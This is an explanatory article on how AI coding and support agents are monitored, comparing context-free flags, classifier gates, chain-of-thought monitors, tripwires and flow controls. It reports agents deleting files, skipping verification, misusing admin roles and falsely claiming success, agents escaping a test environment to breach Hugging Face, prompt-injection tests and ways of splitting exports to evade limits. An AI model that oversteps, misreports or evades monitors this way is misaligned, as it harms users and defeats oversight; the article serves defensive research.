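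Coding agents often overstep in ordinary work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine programming tasks and checked for changes nobody had requested. The agent program smolagents, running GPT-5, altered the user's written description of a function in 50.5% of code-writing tasks and deleted files without being asked in 24% of file-management tasks. Both actions would look fairly normal against a baseline built from those runs. The problem varies greatly between agents. Claude Code altered the description in only 2.2% of code-writing tasks.

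Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a baseline built only from actions that a person has approved could still contain most of the dangerous ones.

### Steps that never happen

An agent can also do harm by leaving out a step. If the support agent closes a ticket about an overheating battery without telling the safety team, it makes no dangerous tool call to flag. A monitor can detect the omission only if its reference includes the missing step.

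A plan works well for detecting an omitted step if it lists that step, because an alignment then counts the step as missing. A baseline is less useful for steps that are rarely needed. If one ticket in 500 needs the safety team, a run that wrongly leaves the team out looks like a normal run. An overseer could write a rule that every ticket about a fire risk must go to the safety team, but the monitor would then have to recognise which tickets are about a fire risk.

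Some omissions leave a trace in the tool call. In another incident from Anthropic's log, an agent's attempt to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. A monitor that compares arguments with those of earlier runs could flag that option. It would have no such argument to flag if an agent never read an important file. Do and colleagues used a language model to check whether agents had read the right files. It found problems in 22% to 33% of code-writing cases, but these include cases where agents read more than they needed.

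### What the user's request adds

A semantic monitor can compare an action with what the user wanted. A well-documented example is the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and has more than twenty default rules about what to block. Anthropic lets some actions skip the classifier, including file reads, searches and edits inside the project. The classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

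The classifier first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step. This second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
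| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the data thefts were 1,000 generated attempts. The overeager actions were 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The agents in those cases were also trying to help, so the miss rate doesn't measure how well the classifier would catch an agent that was hiding its purpose.

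In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but found something that looked like the user's consent and didn't check whether that consent covered the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also varied what the classifier read. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Including the user's messages therefore helped mainly by preventing false alarms, though it also led to some extra misses. Adding the agent's own text and tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

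Giving the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings reduced misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

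There is also some evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users who choose auto mode may differ in other ways, so the classifier might not explain the whole difference.

Even a classifier that reads intent will block mostly harmless actions if dangerous ones are rare enough. If ten actions in a million are dangerous, a classifier that catches 83% of them and blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would block about 8 dangerous actions and 4,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 0.2%, about twice that of the context-free monitor in the earlier example.

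### When the request is unclear

Semantic monitors can do much worse when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped. One reason is that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project, and the classifier doesn't review those edits.

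The classifier also did no better than chance on the 160 actions it did judge. It missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others, so it blocked about 30% of actions whether or not they were authorised. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult, and they ran the test before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, so their rates don't contradict Anthropic's. But vague requests are common, and a monitor can't compare an action with limits that the user never stated.

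OpenAI has a similar safeguard, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. A separate agent approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for part of that reduction, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

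No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models without any such safeguards, so we can learn little from this test about how much the classifier contributes.

### Telling the monitor where the boundaries are

A monitor also needs information about what the overseer considers dangerous. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested how much it helps to state this explicitly. Beno's company, Agent Approve, develops a monitor of this kind. Most of the systems tested were decision models, which answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. Each system read a single tool call and estimated whether the call matched each of 23 rules about risky actions, such as permanently deleting data or sending a message to another person.

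One version of the test stated each rule in a single sentence, and the other added examples and counterexamples. For permanent deletion, for instance, these showed that deleting temporary files counts and moving files to the bin doesn't. These are the results for Jev 1.14, the model Agent Approve chose for its product.

| Test cases | Rules | Rule matches detected | Harmless actions interrupted |
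|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | One sentence each | 89.3% | 77 of 252 (30.6%) |
| Main test | With examples | 98.2% | 12 of 252 (4.8%) |
| New scenarios | One sentence each | 84.6% | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| New scenarios | With examples | 95.6% | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |

In the main test, the examples improved detection for all 23 models compared and reduced false positives for 21 of them. Small error rates add up when a monitor checks many rules. With the one-sentence rules, Jev wrongly matched a rule only 2.5% of the time, but it interrupted nearly a third of harmless actions because it checked each action against 23 rules.

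The models never saw the user's request, so this improvement came from a clearer policy, not from reading intent. Part of it may also reflect definitions, because the correct answers followed the longer rules and a model that reasonably interpreted a short rule more narrowly would have been marked wrong. The tool calls were synthetic, and Beno excluded questions that the call alone couldn't settle, such as some about whether a destination belonged to the project. The high scores therefore don't cover many of the cases in which an agent takes a usual action on the wrong target.

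### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors with and without access to this reasoning, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

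This comparison is only indirect evidence about context-free flags, because both kinds of monitor were language models, and even the action-only one was a semantic monitor that interpreted what the agent had done. A context-free monitor can't detect a harmful aim that appears only in the reasoning. But it may catch what an action-only language model misses, because it can compare the action with past behaviour. Rules learned from normal runs made a large difference in the TraceAegis tests.

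Some of OpenAI's evaluations also favour monitors that read reasoning. In one group, the researchers change something in the model's environment and ask the monitor to work out why the model's behaviour changed, which it often can't determine from actions alone. A monitor that only has to stop a data leak must recognise the leak but doesn't need to identify the reason for it.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that pass their data through the same layers several times. In several examples from one small model, more passes led to shorter final answers that left out the cue behind the answer, even though the reasoning still mentioned it. However, the "actions" in these examples were written answers, which can leave out an explanation, while an action such as deleting a database requires the model to issue a command.

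*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) studies tool-using agents that secretly pursue a side task. Access to an agent's reasoning helped monitors when the agent revealed the side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The researchers still showed monitors only the actions in their main tests, because an agent's reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what it is doing.

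Even when the reasoning contains a warning sign, a monitor may not recognise it. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell from an agent's reasoning that its reply would leak a secret, with the secret itself hidden so that they couldn't simply look for it. Across 1,995 calls, Jev 1.14 had an AUROC of 0.60, and GPT-5-nano had 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

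A probe, a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activity, scored 0.93 on the same stretches of reasoning. Unlike the other two monitors, it had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. Jev's poor result still contrasts with its 98.2% detection rate in Beno's test, where the evidence was in the command it was judging.

### The price of reading

Semantic monitors cost more to run than simple rules, such as counting the rows in a database query, which costs almost nothing. By Beno's figures, Jev costs $0.46 per thousand checks and typically answers in 120 milliseconds. If a company's agents complete a million runs a day with 40 tool calls each, checking every call would cost about $18,400 a day with Jev and about $210,000 with the most expensive model in the comparison.

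Reading whole runs is more expensive still. If a monitor rereads everything after each step, then over a run of n steps it has to read

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

steps, which comes to 820 for a run of 40. Reusing earlier computation lowers the cost. Checking less often does too, but it gives the agent more time to do damage.

Language models can also make mistakes that a simple count wouldn't. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can err, especially in adversarial or unusual contexts, and that it evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. Text written by the agent, or planted by an attacker in a web page or file, can also mislead a monitor that reads it, so Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool outputs from its classifier.

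This protection leaves the classifier with less information about where the agent got its facts. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. The missing search result might also have shown that the job belonged to somebody else.

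## What job can a context-free flag do in overseeing an agent that is not trusted?

A flag's usefulness depends as much on the setting as on the monitor. The table compares aviation, insider-threat programmes, hospital wards and AI agents on six conditions.

| | Aircraft | Employees | Hospital patients | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed plan? | Yes, the clearance | Seldom more than a job description | No, only limits for vital signs | Sometimes, but the agent may have written it |
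| How bounded is normal behaviour? | Tightly in cruise, loosely in turns and descents | Loosely | By the body, but differently for each patient | Tightly in a fixed workflow, loosely in open-ended work |
| How rare is danger? | Very rare | Probably very rare; true rate unknown | Fairly common, since the patients are ill | Probably very rare; true rate unknown |
| Is the subject adversarial? | Almost never | Yes, in the cases that matter | No | Possibly |
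| How cheaply can somebody check a flag? | With a radio call | With a detailed investigation | With a walk to the bedside | In minutes for a person, seconds for a model |
| Can somebody stop the harm in time? | Usually, if only by moving other aircraft | Often not | Usually | Yes, if the system holds the action until the check is done |

In most rows, AI agents are closer to employees than to aircraft, but they are much easier to interrupt than either. A company can hold an agent's tool call for as long as a check takes, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and few employees would put up with a check on every file they opened.

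### Making an agent easier to monitor

A company can create some of the conditions that help air traffic controllers. For the customer-support agent, it could replace the general database tool with one that returns only the record of the customer who wrote in. The agent could no longer export the table, and its harmless runs would vary less. Partnership on AI similarly contrasts agents that have predefined tools and workflows with agents that choose and combine tools themselves.

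Developers can also make more actions reversible. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line tool for agents that keeps changes to files in a separate layer until it has checked them, then applies or discards them. The tool checks network requests before sending them, because nobody can take back data that another computer has received.

Narrowing the task makes the agent less useful. An agent that can open only one record at a time can't warn 4,000 customers about a product recall, so someone else has to. Narrowing the task also requires developers to know the limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood cite fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for human oversight but are simple enough that designers can build in the limits. They argue that designers can't build such controls if the context changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended.

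No design choice will make dangerous runs common enough to fix the base-rate problem, or make a hostile agent honest.

### As the only alarm

A context-free flag can be the only alarm if harmless runs almost never set it off and there is a safe response whatever the cause. A support agent with a fixed workflow might qualify. If it requests a second customer's record, the system can stop the run and pass the conversation to a member of staff. A false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes.

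Open-ended work is harder to monitor, even when the monitor is looking for something fairly common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways to detect false successes, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but hasn't. It tests language-model judges against a structural detector, a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. When each flagged 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%.

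But half of the detector's flags were false. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes and that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. If only ten runs in a million were bad, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 7 true flags and 54,000 false ones.

### As a filter for a costlier monitor

A filter chooses which runs a more expensive monitor reads. In the earlier example, a context-free monitor checked a million runs a day and raised 9 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose those runs go to a language model that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

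9 × 0.9 ≈ 8 true flags

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false flags

Reviewers now get about 108 flags, and precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%. At five minutes each, the flags take nine hours to review instead of more than 830. The language model reads only about 1% of the runs. Together, the two monitors detect 81% of the dangerous runs (0.9 × 0.9).

This calculation assumes that the language model wrongly keeps only 1% of the flagged harmless runs. But these are the oddest of the harmless runs, so a model that errs on 1% of ordinary runs might err on 20% of them. For example, an agent that fetches 4,000 records because of a recall has an unusual row count, and a model with no information about the recall may also mistake the fetch for theft. At a 20% error rate, reviewers would get 2,000 false flags and 8 true ones, a precision of 0.4%.

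The figures for Anthropic's two-stage classifier suggest that 1% is optimistic. Its second stage kept about 89% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught, close to the assumed 90%, but also about 5% of the false flags. At those rates, the example would produce 8 true flags and about 470 false ones. Both of Anthropic's stages read the same text and differ only in their final instruction, so they may share more mistakes than two unrelated monitors would.

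Adding monitors to the chain also doesn't help it detect more if they all share the same weakness. For example, a language model that relies on an approved plan may miss the same harmful step as the context-free monitor.

Combining monitors that miss different failures causes another problem, because a dangerous run reaches a reviewer only if both monitors catch it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a simulation in which a lightweight monitor passed suspicious steps to a language-model judge. With an assumed accuracy for the judge, the system kept 83% of the detection achieved by judging every step, using 8% of the judge calls. With the judge's measured accuracy, it saved as many calls but kept only 43% of the detection. The judge caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted context, which the lightweight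 monitor was partly designed to catch.

Ideally, both monitors flag the dangerous runs but rarely flag the same harmless one. Designers can also combine the two monitors' scores instead of letting either monitor overrule the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for chat in which a probe of the model's internal activity screens everything, and a second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of cases, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, and it used over 40 times less computation than a classifier without the first stage. Agents' actions may be harder to screen, and even a 0.05% rate would produce 500 flags in a million runs.

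The second monitor can't correct the filter's misses, because it never reads those runs. A company could also send the second monitor a random 1% of the unflagged runs, which would roughly double the number it reads. At one missed dangerous run a day, the sample would include one about every hundred days. Sampling is better at revealing a sudden large failure. If a planted instruction caused 500 dangerous runs that the filter missed, the sample would contain about five of them. But the second monitor would have to recognise them, and it wouldn't if it had the same blind spot as the filter.

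### What a filter missed in practice

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* tests a filter on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe. The filter uses rules about risky actions instead of a baseline. Some rules cover single actions, and others cover sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. A language model wrote and revised the rules using examples of earlier mistakes, and revised the auditor's instructions at the same time.

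| What the language model audits | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Actions chosen by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than auditing everything. It missed ten unsafe runs that the full audit caught. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by element number, so the filter had no information about what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

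These detection rates may be too high. The auditing model's provider had safeguards that sometimes refused to process harmful material, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Of the revised system's 59 detections, 14 depended entirely on a refusal. Without them, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. The false alarm rate was also unstable. It was 24.2% on another set of runs, and even 5.9% would mean 59,000 false flags in a million harmless runs.

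### As a tripwire

A tripwire reacts to a few actions that should never occur in the agent's job, such as deleting a production database, switching off logging or exporting the customer table. Suppose the agent does a million runs a day, ten of them dangerous, and the tripwire catches only three of those ten and also flags one harmless run. Three of its four daily flags are then true, and this precision of 75% is high enough for the system to block the action automatically and call a person every time.

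Simple tripwires might have been enough to stop some of the actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic. In one case, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of software running on a computing cluster). In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A limit on the number of processes Claude could kill and a ban on granting that role would have caught both without a judgement about what the user wanted.

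Anthropic has also added "hard denies" to auto mode for actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard deny isn't context-free, because it still depends on a language model to recognise the leak.

An agent may get around a tripwire. A ban on queries that return more than 1,000 rows would stop the original export, but the agent could copy the same 200,000 rows with 200 queries of 1,000 rows each. A running count of all rows leaving the database is harder to avoid. An overseer can also plant a decoy, such as a fake customer record that no legitimate task needs. Any attempt to open it raises a flag, and the agent may not be able to tell it from a real record.

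### As a record for later investigation

Flags that nobody acts on at the time can still help investigators later. Suppose a company learns that a supplier's document contained hidden instructions, and finds that 200 runs opened it, ten of which were dangerous (a base rate of 5%). A monitor that detects 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would have flagged nine of the ten dangerous runs and about two of the others. Its precision among these 200 runs is 83%, compared with 0.09% across a whole day's runs.

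Flags served both as a filter and as the starting point for an investigation during a real intrusion in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into part of the company's systems, which host AI models and datasets. The attack was revealed by the company's anomaly detection, which used a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. Staff then used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents were running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment.

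Detection came too late to prevent all the harm. The intruders had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend and gained access to credentials and some internal datasets. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

Investigators also need a log that the agent can't alter. The system in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* stores its records in a separate environment, where agents can't read or change them. An agent can still write misleading reasoning into its log, but it can't delete the record of its actions.

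### Enforcing the plan instead of flagging departures

Software can also prevent an agent from leaving its plan. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from plans they have only in their context. They also tested executors, programs that control which step comes next. These raised the share of completed tasks from 48% to 92% on the household chores in ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the executor that did best on ALFWorld tries several plans and chooses the most promising result, which isn't possible when an action can't be undone.

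Fixing the plan also protects against hidden instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. A simple program then carries it out and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. The tools' output never goes back to the model that wrote the plan, so text in a web page or an email can't change the plan.

An attacker may still be able to change the data that a step uses. If the plan is to read an invoice and pay it, a forged invoice can supply the attacker's account number without changing the order of steps. SPA can prevent this with information-flow control, which labels data by how far the system trusts it and who may see it. The labels follow the data from step to step, so a payment tool could accept account numbers only from trusted sources.

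This protection blocks a lot of legitimate work. Across 949 attempted attacks, four succeeded against the fixed plan alone and none once Girrens and Wang added the flow limits. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data in sensitive actions. A support agent's main job is to act on emails from strangers, so limits this strict could stop most of its work. The tests used a small model, and a stronger one might complete more tasks, but many would still need outside data.

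A complete plan is also hard to write for an agent that browses the web or operates a computer. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that designs that rely on one have so far worked only in simple settings with a small, well-defined set of actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes plans with branches for the different screens an agent might encounter. Agents using these plans kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but an attacker could still use a misleading screen to steer the agent into a branch that suited the attack.

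### Limiting where data can go

FLOWSH records which files and network sources a command uses, and checks their labels before data leaves or a protected file changes. If an agent has read both a confidential design document and an untrusted web page, FLOWSH blocks it from sending data to a public address unless somebody approves. FLOWSH doesn't need a plan, and it doesn't take into account the agent's reason for sending the data.

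Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a lax sandbox that often had to ask for approval because it couldn't guarantee that most actions were safe. FLOWSH needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task, 5.8 times fewer than the sandbox, and 22.5 times fewer on command-line tasks. It completed 88.2% of the office tasks, compared with 96.1% for the sandbox. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first approval it requested was for the attack, so a reviewer wouldn't have had to approve harmless actions beforehand.

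The simulated reviewer in these tests never made a mistake, unlike the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Kim and colleagues also tested FLOWSH without a reviewer. None of 40 attacks succeeded, even though the attacker took complete control of the model's output once the planted text reached it. All 51 attacks succeeded against the lax sandbox. But without approvals, FLOWSH completed only 58.8% of the office tasks. Depending on the test, it also took 17% to 34% longer than the sandbox and used 17% to 55% more tokens.

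### Combining rules with models

Layered checks give up guarantees to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects text before it enters an agent's memory, reaches a tool or leaves the system. Rules block obvious violations, a small language model on the same computer checks the rest, and difficult cases go to a larger model. The system can also remove a dangerous passage and let the remaining text through.

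The system let 12.5% of 88 attacks succeed. It allowed 37 of 38 harmless cases (97.4%) and added an average of 0.69 seconds to each. A rule-based product in the same comparison allowed every harmless case but let 45.5% of attacks succeed.

Attack success rose to 20.4% without the larger model. Removing the smaller one raised the share of cases sent to the larger model from 15.9% to 94.3% and made each case take much longer, with no gain in security. The system still referred about a third of the attack cases to a person, so its protection depends partly on that person's answers.

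| System | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on harmless work |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, fixed plan only | 4 of 949 | 53.0% of tasks completed |
| SPA, with flow limits | 0 of 949 | 29.0% of tasks completed |
| FLOWSH, without approvals | 0 of 40 | 58.8% of office tasks completed |
| Token-Flow Firewall | 11 of 88 | 97.4% of cases allowed |

The tests used different attacks, tasks and models, so the table doesn't rank the systems. Allowing a harmless action is also an easier standard to meet than completing a whole task.

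### What a monitor gains by not understanding

A context-free flag's main advantages are that it is fast and needs little computing power. In the study of false successes, the structural detector ran 3,364 times faster than the language-model judge and didn't need a graphics processor. A company can run such a check on every tool call and hold each call until the check finishes.

A context-free monitor can also work with less private information. It can count rows and record tool names without reading customers' messages. Wang and colleagues use a small local model partly because a remote one would receive sensitive material from the agent.

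Language models may also refuse to read the runs that most need attention, while a row count works the same way however alarming the material is. In the filter study, the provider's safeguards rejected an audit of a task that involved taking screenshots "silently" every few seconds. Changing the audit instructions didn't help, but removing that word did. Commercial models also refused to process the attack log at Hugging Face, so its staff used a model they could run on the company's own computers.

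An agent's explanations also can't change a row count, so a context-free monitor, unlike Anthropic's classifier, doesn't need protection from them. But an agent or an attacker can still manipulate what the monitor measures, and the earlier padding attack did so with almost no effort. A good measure is harder to manipulate. For example, a data thief can lower an accurate count of all the rows taken only by taking fewer rows.

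### If the agent is trying to avoid the monitor

A monitor's detection rate on ordinary mistakes or clumsy attacks is a poor guide to its performance against the deliberate adversary that AI control allows for. Suppose careful planning by the agent reduces the filter's detection rate from 90% to 10%. Out of ten dangerous runs, the filter then sends the second monitor only one, along with 10,000 harmless runs, and reviewers get about 101 flags, of which one is correct. A better second monitor can't recover the other nine because the filter never sends them to it.

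Tripwires and enforced limits depend less on the agent's motives, but some of them still trust the agent too much to be used for overseeing an untrusted one. Girrens and Wang protect the plan from outside text, but their design doesn't address alignment failures in the model that writes the plan. That model could include the export, as could any agent that writes its own plan, and the program would carry it out unless the flow limits forbade it.

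As tested, FLOWSH had a similar gap. An agent that had read only trusted data could send confidential data to any address, on the assumption that no attacker was influencing it. Kim and colleagues point out that removing this exception would also catch leaks the model starts by itself, though it might require more approvals and let the agent complete fewer tasks.

The company can limit quantity without assuming anything about the agent's motives. The support agent looks up about 2,000 customers a day, so a hard limit of 2,500 should rarely interfere with its work. If the agent kept up its normal work and used the rest of its allowance to steal records, it could take about 500 a day and would need about 400 days to copy all 200,000. The company would also have to limit the combined total for all copies of the agent.
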